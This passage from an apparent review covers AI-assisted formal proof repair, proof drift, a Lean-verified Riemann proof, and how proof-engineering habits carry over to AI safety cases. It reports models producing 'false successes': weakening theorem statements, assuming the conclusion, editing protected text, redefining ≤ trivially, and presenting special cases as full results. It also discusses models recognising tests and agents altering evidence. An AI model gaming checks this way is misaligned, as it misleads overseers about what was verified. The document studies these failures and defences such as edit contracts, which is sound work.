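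The system depends on people with limited time, many of them volunteers. Mathlib's dashboard has a separate list of neglected proposals with no assigned reviewer, and one example in the paper had spent 75 days in review. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck on the library's recent growth. Reviewers rarely need to check whether a proof is valid, because Lean does that. They judge whether the definitions are useful, whether the result belongs in the library and whether others can build on it.

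AI makes this shortage worse by producing valid proofs faster than people can review them. *Autoformalizing the calculation of $\pi_3(S^2)$* (2026) describes a topology proof that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote in the proof assistant Agda. The code did not meet the standards of the library it was meant for, and the researchers found Codex's logs hard to understand and less useful than they had hoped. They do not consider the project finished until it has made a proper contribution to the library. They plan to review the code themselves, then discuss with the maintainers how to submit it in pieces without overloading the reviewers.

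## Can AI repair a formal proof without changing what it proves?

Language models can now repair many broken proofs, but a model that can edit the whole file can more easily make it pass by weakening the theorem. Suppose the hospital's engineers rewrite their filter to handle tablets, which breaks the proof that it never passes a dose above the listed maximum, and they ask a model to fix it. The model could find a new proof, or it could add an assumption to the theorem that every dose reaching the filter is already below the maximum. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of the new theorem, which is true but no longer covers the doses the filter exists to stop.

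PUMPKIN Pi uses fixed rules to derive a repaired statement from the old one. A language model doesn't use such rules, so engineers need another way to make sure that the theorem is still the one they wanted.

### From a second attempt to a working agent

In *Baldur*, First and Ringer (2023) trained a language model to write a whole Isabelle proof from a theorem's statement. Most earlier systems had used a model to suggest one step at a time. *Baldur* proved 47.9% of 6,336 theorems this way. When Isabelle rejected a proof, a second model received the statement, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and tried again. In one example, the failed proof used induction on a set that might be infinite, and Isabelle reported that it could not determine which induction rule to use. A working proof specifies a rule that covers both finite and infinite sets.

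The second model added 1.5 percentage points, even after First and Ringer allowed for the extra computing it used. But it repaired the model's own mistakes, not proofs that had worked until somebody changed a definition. *Baldur* also could not alter the theorem, because the test program inserted only the new proof into the original file.

Training a model to repair proofs takes many examples of failures, which are scarce because people publish only their finished proofs. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes making about 260,000 broken versions of 39,492 correct Lean proofs, for instance by replacing a theorem the proof cited with a similar one that didn't quite apply. A small model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1% of the test proofs in a single attempt before training on these examples, and 27.4% afterwards. It did slightly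 better, at 31.2%, if it didn't also have to explain the error. But the explanations helped other models. DeepSeek, a larger model, repaired 4% of the proofs with the untrained model's explanations and 29% with the trained model's.

In this study, a repair succeeded if the output compiled, but that test may not be enough. At one stage of the project, the researchers asked a model to plant a particular error in a proof without changing the theorem statement. The model often ignored the instructions and sometimes changed the statement.

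The seL4 proofs are a harder test because each depends on so much else. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (52%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with only five. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. Among the groups with at least ten theorems, the model did worst on the one that connects the C code to the specification, proving 13 of 46.

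With each theorem, the researchers also gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On one group of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. A maintainer might not be able to give the same help after a change to the kernel, because nobody knows yet which lemmas the new proof will need. The 52% therefore probably overstates how many broken proofs the model could repair unaided.

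These models are small enough for a company to run cheaply, so they don't show the limit of what AI can do. Larger models now work as agents that read and edit the project's files, run the prover, read the errors and try again for hours or days. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code took about 96 hours to write a proof of about 7,800 lines that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The agent used an existing proof about a similar stage as a template, which had taken human experts several months. It found that one part of the template, about programs that run forever, did not carry over, and it proved a counterexample. The finished theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate.

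That theorem is narrower than its template, but anyone who reads it can see the restriction. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on open mathematical problems. The models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. For the hospital's filter, changing one quantifier could turn "the filter blocks every dose above the maximum" into "the filter blocks some dose above the maximum".

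### Two tests for a repair

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, call such a result a false success. The build succeeds, but only because the model changed something it had no authority to change. CAPRI is a tool for repairing Isabelle proofs that treats the language model as an untrusted source of edits. If R is the original set of files, R′ the repaired set and C an edit contract, CAPRI's rule for accepting a repair is:

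Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C)

Build means that Isabelle accepts the repaired files. A separate program checks Conforms, which means that the contract permits every difference between the original and repaired files. Build depends only on the repaired files, R′, so even a perfect kernel could not detect a false success, in which those files are valid but differ from the originals in a way the contract forbids.

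An edit contract is a short file that a program can read. It names the theorem, marks the region the model may edit, and fixes the version of Isabelle and the number of attempts. It also lists forbidden commands, such as "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof. For a repair that may change only the proof, the checker requires three things:

- every byte outside the marked region is the same as before;
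- the named theorem is still there;
- the new text contains no forbidden command.

The checker rejects a repair that adds a blank line in the wrong place. Woodcock and colleagues made it this strict because people can audit an exact boundary more easily than a judgement about which changes are minor. As a test, they replaced a theorem with "True", which is trivial to prove. Isabelle accepted the file, but the checker rejected it.

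### What 180 repair runs showed

The researchers tried CAPRI on twelve broken proofs from four Isabelle projects that they maintain. Six were real failures from the projects' histories, and the researchers made the other six by deleting the proof from a working file. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have appeared since.

They compared five workflows, which differed in how many attempts the model had, what it could edit, and whether it saw Isabelle's error message at the start. Each workflow tried each of the twelve proofs three times, for 36 runs per workflow and 180 in all.

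| Workflow | Attempts | Model can edit | Error message in first request | Valid repairs | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | Whole file | No | 22 of 36 | 0 |
| One attempt with error message | 1 | Whole file | Yes | 24 of 36 | 0 |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 4 | Whole file | Yes | 31 of 36 | 3 |
| Repeated attempts, delayed error message | Up to 4 | Whole file | No | 32 of 36 | 3 |
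| Repeated attempts, proof only | Up to 4 | Proof body | Yes | 29 of 36 | 0 |

Isabelle accepted the final candidate in 144 runs. The repair was valid in 138 of these, and the other six were false successes, in which the model had changed protected text. False successes made up about 4% of the accepted candidates, or 9% in the two workflows where they occurred. Another 31 runs were what Woodcock and colleagues call safe failures, in which Isabelle rejected the proof but the model had left the protected text alone. In two of the remaining five runs, Isabelle rejected the proof and the model had also changed protected text. In the other three, the model's output was unusable.

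In one of the six false successes, the model added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, as in the hospital example. In the other five, it deleted text around the proof, which broke the contract but may not have weakened the theorem it was repairing. Only one of the six is therefore a clear case of a model proving a different theorem.

All six came from two of the twelve tasks, and the counts for each task imply that at least four came from the single task that no workflow repaired. With so few tasks this is only a hint, but it is worrying because engineers are most likely to give a model the proofs they can't repair themselves.

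The most useful comparison is between the two repeated workflows that showed the model the error message from the start. When the model could edit the whole file, it produced 31 valid repairs and three false successes. When it could return only the body of the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs and no violations. Violations were impossible in the second workflow because its interface gave the model no way to edit the theorem, its assumptions or the definitions.

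The narrower, proof-only interface seems to have only small drawbacks. The difference of two valid repairs comes entirely from one task, which involved renaming the terms in a rule. The proof-only workflow also used about 13% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a later exploratory trial, the same model used the proof-only interface with two successful repairs as examples and produced 33 valid repairs out of 36. However, the improvement might have been due to chance or to the researchers' switch to a different service for running the model.

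Woodcock and colleagues recommend the proof-only interface as the default, with wider authority only when a repair needs it. Their results support this, but the percentages are weak evidence about other projects because twelve proofs are a small sample and three runs on the same proof are not independent. The checker is also ordinary software that nobody has verified.

### Cheating inside the permitted region

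Protecting the text of a specification does not always protect its meaning. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software in Lean, restores everything outside the regions agents may edit before grading, so an agent gains nothing by weakening the specification's text. But besides proofs, agents write programs and definitions that the specification refers to, so its meaning depends partly on what they write.

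A specification may require one value to be at most another (≤) but let the agent define ≤ for its own type of data. If the agent defines ≤ to be true of any two values, it can prove the specification whatever the program computes. An agent can also prove its theorems about one function and attach a different one for the computer to run. *Vero* screens the agents' definitions for tricks like these. It also lists the axioms behind each proof, which are the statements assumed without proof, and it rejected 368 results because of this check.

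The hospital's engineers would face the same risk if they let a model rewrite both the filter and the code that calculates a dose from a number of tablets. The theorem could still say "no dose above the maximum" after the model had changed what counted as a dose. CAPRI's proof-only interface prevents this, but if a contract lets the model edit definitions, someone has to read them.

### How a controller's main theorem lost its content

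Each of CAPRI's runs concerned one proof. Over a long project, a proof can also drift, as many edits that each looked acceptable gradually change what it establishes. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, found that this had happened in their own work on a controller for two water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, water runs from there into the lower one, and the controller adjusts the pump at regular intervals. The researchers wanted to prove that it met four requirements:

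- safety, meaning that neither tank overflows;
- settling, meaning that the water reaches its target level within a set time;
- tracking, meaning that it stays there while the target is unchanged;
- availability, meaning that the system works acceptably for enough of the time.

They began with nine files containing the definitions and the main theorem statements, with ten proofs left to complete. ChatGPT proposed proofs and supporting lemmas, Isabelle checked them, and a developer chose which version to keep. At that stage, nothing prevented changes to the surrounding definitions. The project grew to sixteen files and about 6,250 lines, and Isabelle accepted all of it, with no gaps marked "sorry".

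The researchers then compared the result with the original outline. Of the 100 original declarations (named definitions and theorems), 84 had the same formal content and 16 had changed. Some changes were necessary. Four of them supplied definitions missing from the outline or tidied up how a requirement used those terms, and four made the assumptions about the tanks more explicit. Six others concerned safety. The outline required the water level to stay below the tank's capacity, but the later version allowed it to equal the capacity. A tank filled to capacity therefore counted as safe, and the monitoring program would report no problem.

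The worst change was to the main theorem. The table shows it in simplified form. A trace is a record of how the system behaves over time.

| | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | The settings are allowed, and the trace comes from the controller running the tanks | Safety, settling, tracking and availability hold |
| After drift | The settings are allowed, and settling, tracking and availability hold | Safety, settling, tracking and availability hold |

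The later theorem's proof is correct, but it establishes only safety. The other three requirements appear in the conclusion because they are among the assumptions. The project exported the result under the name "double_tank_end_to_end_assurance", so a reader who saw the name and a successful build would reasonably have believed that all four requirements had been proved.

The study can't show how much of this was due to the model. ChatGPT suggested the edits, but a person accepted them, and the records don't always show which model was in use. The researchers also classified the 16 changes themselves, and no outsider has reviewed their classification.

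### Rebuilding the proof under contracts

To recover, Woodcock and colleagues kept both versions. They used the original nine files to fix what they had to prove, and drew on the sixteen-file version for lemmas and proof ideas. They rebuilt the ten unfinished proofs in order, starting with the physics of the tanks, then the controller, then the four requirements. Each repair had to pass both of CAPRI's tests, and they began each new repair from the last accepted version.

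Where possible, the contract allowed changes only to the proof. If a proof needed a new definition, a developer had to approve a wider contract that named the change and kept the original goal on record. The last of the ten steps needed a wider contract, which allowed edits to four of the nine files. Isabelle and the contract checker accepted the finished reconstruction on 31 July 2026.

The new main theorem derives all four requirements from a list of numerical conditions that it assumes the trace satisfies, instead of assuming settling, tracking and availability. But nobody has yet proved that the controller's traces satisfy those conditions. Some of the conditions are strong, including a strict form of safety and a form of tracking, so much of the original problem remains to be proved. The researchers separately proved that the water levels stay within their physical limits however many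 times the control cycle repeats.

The reconstructed theorem therefore falls short of the original goal, as the drifted one did. However, the project's records now list the missing step as DT-R011, with an exact statement to prove, so anyone who reads them can find it. The drifted theorem's confident title hid the same kind of gap.

Contracts would have exposed most of the drift as it happened, because each change to a protected statement would have needed explicit approval. But they can't stop people from approving a series of changes that add up to a weaker theorem. The audit found the damage because it compared the latest version with the first one rather than the previous one.

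### When the old statement has to go

Some broken proofs can't be repaired without changing a definition or an assumption. The Coq users in Ringer's study usually dealt with a broken proof by changing something earlier in the file, which a model can't do if it is allowed to edit only the body of the proof.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a large repair of this kind. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It groups objects by age and often collects only the younger ones, since most objects are needed only briefly. This is safe as long as the collector has a record of every older object that points to a younger one. If the record is incomplete, the collector might discard an object still in use.

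The original proof covered programs that never alter an object after creating it. In such programs an older object can't point to a younger one, and the proof relied on this as an invariant. Wang's project extended the collector to programs that do alter objects, which made the invariant false. When a program makes an older object point to a younger one, the collector has to record that pointer and treat the younger object as still in use. The new invariant is that the collector has recorded every such pointer.

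Keeping the old invariant as an assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would then have applied only to memory with no such pointers, which excludes the programs the extension was meant to cover. This would have been the same kind of failure as in the water-tank theorem, where an assumption removed the hard part of the problem.

OpenAI's Codex worked on the repair from 22 April to 3 May 2026, after more than a year of human groundwork. It was active for about 59 hours and received 415 prompts from people. Codex suggested the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition. Wang accepted it only after checking it against how the collector works. Under the project's rules, Codex could add lemmas but had to discuss new definitions, and it could not add a precondition to the specification without evidence that the program needed one. These rules worked like an edit contract,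 except that a person enforced them.

Coq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit checked whether the C program's specification guaranteed everything the theorem assumed. It found that the specification still contained the old invariant, which also carried over into the conditions for each step of the collection. The invariant came from the original human proof, not from Codex. CAPRI's checker would have missed it because it looks for unauthorized changes, and the problem here was that nobody had made a necessary change.

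The project is a single case, and Wang did not measure whether Codex saved time. The project does show that an AI agent can help find the right new statement as well as prove it. But detecting an unauthorised change requires a different check from detecting an outdated assumption.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. No one could have read it in a day, but the next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did this by answering four questions:

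- Does the Lean statement express the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?
- Is the proof valid?

People had to answer only the first question by reading. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before the proof existed. As Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows, it fits on two lines. In ordinary notation, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, it is:

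if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained this statement and used only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in that file. This comparison serves much the same purpose as CAPRI's contract checker, but it compares the theorems as Lean stores them, not the bytes of the files, so the author may change everything else. Five days later, a group at Anthropic and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones. AI had rewritten almost the whole proof, and anyone could confirm that it still proved the same theorems.

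The fourth question depends on the kernel. Kernels became a concern during 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in them. A bug could let a false theorem through, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Lean's developers responded to the concern by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

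This still requires some trust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that the compiler that builds con-leche could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language whose compiler is very unlikely to contain the same bug. The Riemann proof passed Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several kernels by other people. Con-leche took just over three minutes to check the proof on a powerful computer.

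The kernels had established that the theorem was true, and mathematicians accepted it before anyone had a full, readable explanation of why. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages, and its 22 November version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and experts had already agreed on it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how even a short statement can be formalised incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If an author forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof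 easier.

A paper may also claim more than its valid formal proof establishes. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

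Long definitions are even harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI also wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. Xena considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

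Software specifications are often closer to this case than to the Riemann hypothesis. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified software without human review of the code, while the researchers kept the specifications out of the agents' reach. The researchers still had to trust the kernels, the compilers, a few programs that read input, and the specifications, "where human attention now belongs".

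## Which lessons from proofs carry over to AI assurance arguments?

Proof engineers record what each result depends on, recheck the affected results after every change, and fix the theorem statement before repairing its proof. They also keep components behind stable interfaces and list unproved steps openly. The hospital could adopt all five habits when maintaining its safety case. Software enforces much of this in a proof assistant, but an assurance argument is mostly prose, so how well the habits carry over depends on how much of the argument software can check.

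### An assurance case inside Isabelle

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that lets engineers write an assurance case as an Isabelle document. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard format that covers both GSN and CAE. Engineers enter claims, evidence and the links between them as commands. The text of a claim can be ordinary English with links to Isabelle definitions and theorems.

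Isabelle checks the document as the engineer types. It reports an error if a link points to a claim that doesn't exist, or if evidence appears where the format requires a claim. Anything that cites a failed item also fails, so if a change to the system breaks a theorem, the errors can lead engineers to the parts of the argument that rely on it. This automates some of the tracing they would otherwise do by hand.

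Foster and colleagues tried the tool on Tokeneer, a system that unlocks the door to a secure area after checking a person's card and, if necessary, fingerprint. For each security requirement, the argument needs three claims: that the formal model describes the system accurately, that the formal statement expresses the requirement, and that the model satisfies the statement. Isabelle can check only the third. For the requirement about who can unlock the door, Foster and colleagues mark the second claim "assumed" and leave it for people to review.

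Foster and colleagues proved three of Tokeneer's six requirements. Under another requirement, the door may unlock automatically only at or near the person's permitted hours. In the formal version that Tokeneer's developers had proposed, the clock never advances during the relevant operation, so a statement about time could be trivially true. Isabelle's kernel would accept a proof of such a statement, but the researchers noticed the problem and left the requirement unproved.

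The hospital could use the same tool to connect the proof about its filter to the rest of its argument. It could also enter the pharmacists' test report, with a version and a date. Isabelle would check that the report's entry exists and has the right type, but not whether the pharmacists asked sensible questions.

### The deductive core of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes the argument itself more like a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every reasoning step to be deductive. Where the subclaims alone don't guarantee the parent claim, engineers add a side claim to close the gap:

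(side claim and subclaims) → parent claim

Suppose the hospital argues that the assistant is safe because it handles each known hazard safely. The side claim is that the hospital has found all the hazards, and that claim needs its own evidence, such as a careful hazard analysis.

The method's software checks that everything in the argument connects to a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that the engineers have accepted. It treats each claim as a single unit and does not interpret its wording. It treats every step as sound until a person attaches a defeater, and then works out which claims have lost their support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that any probability attached to the unsupported claims becomes meaningless, though probabilities for the rest of the argument may still be valid.

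*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) adds some checks of meaning. Engineers label each claim with an object, a property and an environment, such as "assistant", "rarely gives dangerous dosing advice" and "hospital wards". They also write rules about which properties conflict and which must appear together. In a case about the drone software ArduCopter, one rule required every assessment to be complete, and the program reported that the case had no claim that the security assessment was complete. The program can find only the omissions and contradictions that engineers have written rules for.

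### Templates for families of products

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* uses argument templates whose logic software can verify. One template splits a claim about every member of a set S into claims about smaller groups, X₁ to Xₙ. The split is sound if the groups cover the whole set:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

For example, the hospital could claim that its filter works for every drug on the pharmacy's list, and support this with separate claims about tablets, liquids and injections. If the pharmacy added a skin patch to the list, software could report that none of these claims covered it. But the software could not detect a drug that the pharmacy stocked but had left off the list.

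The researchers designed the method for product lines, which are families of products with different combinations of features. A supplier that offered the hospital's assistant with ten optional tools could have up to 1,024 configurations, too many to write a separate argument for each. The method produces one argument for the whole family. Extracting the argument for one product must give the same result as building it for that product alone. The researchers used Lean to verify their framework for developing such arguments. When the family changes, a regression analysis identifies which parts of each product's argument may need revision.

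People still have to supply some of the support for an assurance argument, even when it includes an automatic check. In one template, the main claim is that whenever an alarm occurs, the system eventually reaches a safe state. This requirement is written as a formula, and an automatic check of a model of the system finds no violations. The argument also needs claims that the formula expresses the requirement and that finding no violations justifies the conclusion, and both rest on expert opinion.

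| | What software checks | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/SACM | Cited claims, evidence and theorems exist and have the right type; formal proofs are valid | Whether the formal model and statements match the real system and its requirements |
| Assurance 2.0 | The argument has the right shape; no defeater is unresolved; the case follows the engineers' rules | Whether each step is deductive, the evidence is good and the rules are right |
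| Product-line templates | The template's logic is sound; formal conditions such as coverage hold; which parts a change may affect | Whether the sets, models and formulas describe the real products |

### Graydon's challenge

Graydon's 2015 paper *Formal Assurance Arguments* questioned whether formalising assurance arguments was worthwhile. It surveyed twenty proposals for formalising these or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

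Graydon gives an example of an error a machine can miss. Given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person can see that "bank" has two meanings here, but the program treats it as one symbol.

Mistakes of this kind seem to be common in real arguments. An earlier review of three safety arguments found 45 fallacies, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons for a claim and 10 of ambiguous language. According to Graydon, none was a strictly formal fallacy, the type a checker could detect from the argument's form alone. Reviewers also missed fallacies that their colleagues spotted, but nobody knew how often people miss formal ones.

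Formalising an argument can also make it harder to understand. Many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors can't read formal logic, but they need to understand the argument when they change how people use the system. If misunderstandings cause more mistakes than the checker prevents, the system could become less safe. Graydon proposed experiments to measure the effects of formalisation, such as comparing how quickly and accurately people read formal and informal versions of the same argument.

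Most replies to Graydon have been indirect. Rushby argues in a report from the same year that logic separates an argument's reasoning from its subject matter. If reviewers accept the premises of a deductive argument, they must accept its conclusion, so they can concentrate on the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby add in their 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0 that deductive steps leave doubts with "nowhere to hide". This partly answers Graydon, because writing down a missing side claim can help a reviewer even if no machine checks the argument. But Graydon had already pointed out that rewriting "we looked carefully for hazards" as "we found all the hazards" moves the uncertainty without reducing it.

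None of this is the experimental evidence that Graydon asked for. Murugesan and colleagues reported "positive feedback" from people who had used their tools on aviation and nuclear cases, but no measured reduction in errors. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey, described it as still unclear whether formalism increases confidence. Isabelle/SACM provides some evidence of a benefit, since Foster and colleagues had to add conditions missing from Tokeneer's original specification before they could prove its requirements. But those gaps were in the formal description of the system, and Tokeneer's developers had known about them and decided that filling them would add little assurance.

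Graydon and Holloway also examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in an argument. By altering the inventors' own examples, they got implausible results from all twelve. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods tried to judge an argument's logic and strength at the same time. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. In 2024 they had yet to try Graydon and Holloway's examples, though they planned to. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a new method that they call "simple, systematic and sound", which should be tested the same way.

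Graydon's challenge is stronger against translating whole arguments into logic than against simple maintenance checks. The 45 fallacies came from a review of how people had reasoned, so they provide little evidence of how often an update leaves a claim citing an old report. Software can catch that kind of mistake without making the argument harder to read.

### Where an assurance argument differs from a proof

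A kernel can check every inference in a proof, but nothing comparable can check whether evidence is good. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The engines needed the armour even though they had fewer holes, because planes hit heavily there tended not to return and so were missing from the count. The hospital's count would have a similar gap if it included only the dangerous answers that staff reported, because the most harmful answers may be those that nobody recognised as wrong.

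Another difference is that new facts can defeat a warrant but not a proof. If a conclusion C follows logically from A, it still follows from A and B, whatever B is. The hospital's warrant, however, failed as soon as a pharmacist discovered the reworded questions. Assurance 2.0 can reduce this problem by making "the questions are independent" a side claim. The discovery then shows that the side claim is false, but the reasoning step remains valid, so engineers know what to repair. This works only if somebody thought to write down the condition.

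Prose is also ambiguous. One pharmacist might call any dose outside the guidelines dangerous, while another might use the word only for doses likely to injure a patient. The diagram can be ambiguous too. Herd and colleagues point out that GSN leaves experts to decide whether a claim needs all its supporting claims or only one, and how far a context statement applies. Suppose the hospital's main claim rests on a clean test and a working filter. A broken filter undermines the claim if both are needed, but not if either is enough. Two engineers could therefore trace the same fault through the same diagram and disagree about the result. Herd and colleagues propose a mathematical rule for each kind of link, but people must still choose the rule and justify the numbers.

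Finally, an AI system may influence the evidence about itself. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than it would on the wards, whereas a list doesn't change its behaviour when somebody proves a theorem about it. An agent with access to the hospital's files could also change the test questions or the report. Barrett and colleagues conclude that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can lead to harm. They also warn that AI-generated documents may look coherent even when nobody understands the system they describe. Structural checks offer little protection against this, because a coherent but false argument can pass them all. The hospital can at least keep its test questions, marking and records where neither the assistant nor its supplier can alter them.

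### Freezing the claim

Despite these differences, the hospital can lock the wording of its claim before repairing the support for it. Software can compare the old and new wording without determining whether either claim is true.

Suppose an engineer updates the safety case for version 1.1 and tidies the top claim, which was that the assistant gives dangerous dosing advice in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing questions. The engineer shortens "dosing questions" to "questions". The argument still has one top claim and all its links, so it passes every structural check.

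If one question in ten is about dosing, the new claim permits ten times as many dangerous answers per dosing question:

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/100

On wards where staff ask 1,000 questions a day, 100 of them about dosing, the limit has risen from one dangerous answer every ten days to one a day.

A reviewer who checks the reasoning might approve the edit too, because evidence strong enough for the old claim is more than strong enough for the new one. The edit would cause harm at the next update, when the pharmacists would need only 299 clean answers to dosing questions to support the new claim, compared with 2,995 for the old one. An assistant that gave dangerous answers to 1 dosing question in 200, five times the original limit, would pass the shorter test 22% of the time but almost never pass the longer one.

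An edit contract, like those CAPRI uses for proofs, would stop this at the first step. For version 1.1, the hospital's contract might be:

| Part of the safety case | What the update may do |
|---|---|
| Top claim, including the limit of 1 in 1,000 | Nothing |
| Definitions of "dangerous" and "dosing question" | Nothing |
| Context statement | Change "version 1" to "version 1.1" |
| Pharmacists' test report | Replace it with a report on version 1.1 that uses the same definitions and has at least 2,995 clean answers |
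| Filter's test report | Replace it with a report that covers the new phrasing |
| Warrants and assumptions | Make only changes that a named pharmacist has approved |
| List of open gaps | Add a gap, or close one by attaching evidence |

The contract has to protect the definitions as well as the claim. Otherwise, the engineer could leave the claim alone and redefine "dosing question" to include any question that mentions a drug. Labels like those Murugesan and colleagues use might not reveal the change, because an engineer could edit the prose without changing the labels.

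If A is the old safety case, A′ the updated one and C the contract, the hospital's rule for accepting an update would be:

Accept(A, A′, C) = Structure(A′) and Conforms(A, A′, C) and Review(A′)

Software can check the first two conditions, but review requires people to judge the evidence and warrants. For proofs, CAPRI's rule can leave that judgment to Isabelle. Checking a contract can't establish, for instance, whether the new test report was written honestly or whether the test questions still resemble the ones staff ask.

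The claim itself may also need to change, perhaps because staff now ask fifty times as many questions. The people responsible for patients' safety should then approve a new claim as a separate decision, before anyone repairs the support for it. They should compare the new claim with both the original and the latest version, because a series of small edits can weaken a claim, as happened with the water-tank theorem.

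### Recording dependencies and rechecking

Recording dependencies helps, but an assurance argument's record is less complete than a proof's. Isabelle finds every proof that used a deleted lemma, because those proofs no longer check, but if someone deletes the filter's test report, Isabelle/SACM finds only the claims that an engineer linked to it. The absence of an error is therefore weaker evidence that the argument still holds. For example, the filter depended on how version 1 phrased its doses, which the software could not have detected from the document.

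Rechecking carries over well for the structure of the argument, which software can check after every edit, but less well for tests. A proof engineer can try a hundred repairs and keep the one the kernel accepts, because the failed attempts don't make the accepted one less valid. But if the pharmacists repeat a test until they get a clean run, the failed runs still count as evidence.

An assistant with a dangerous-answer rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-question test. If the hospital allows four attempts with fresh questions and reports only a success, the chance rises to:

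1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The hospital should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and keep every result. If it changes the assistant between attempts, each report must also name the configuration it covers. Even if the contract stops an AI agent from changing the claim's wording, letting the agent rerun the test until it passes would weaken the evidence.

### Stable interfaces

Stable interfaces work for assurance arguments where ordinary software can enforce them. The supplier can't guarantee that a retrained model will always write doses in the format the filter needs, but the hospital can add a program that blocks any dose in another format. The argument about the filter would then still hold if the model's phrasing changed, though the assistant might become less useful until somebody updated the program.

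Parts of the argument can have interfaces too. Assurance 2.0 encourages engineers to write reusable fragments, called theories, which experts review once and engineers apply in many cases. The hospital could write a theory for clean-run tests that requires independent questions, a realistic mix of topics, and answers from a named configuration. Murugesan and colleagues' software checks that each use of a theory supplies the properties and evidence the theory requires. The pharmacists would have had to address whether their questions were independent before relying on the test, although the software would have accepted a false statement that they were.

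An interface written in prose works only if people on both sides read it the same way. Rushby warned in 2015 that the engineers who write a subclaim and those who use it may understand its meaning or context differently, and that GSN tools did not check this. The supplier might call a test "realistic" because doctors wrote the questions, while the hospital takes the word to mean that the questions match those on its own wards. A precise requirement, such as the proportion of questions that must be about dialysis patients, leaves less room for misunderstanding.

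### Naming the gaps

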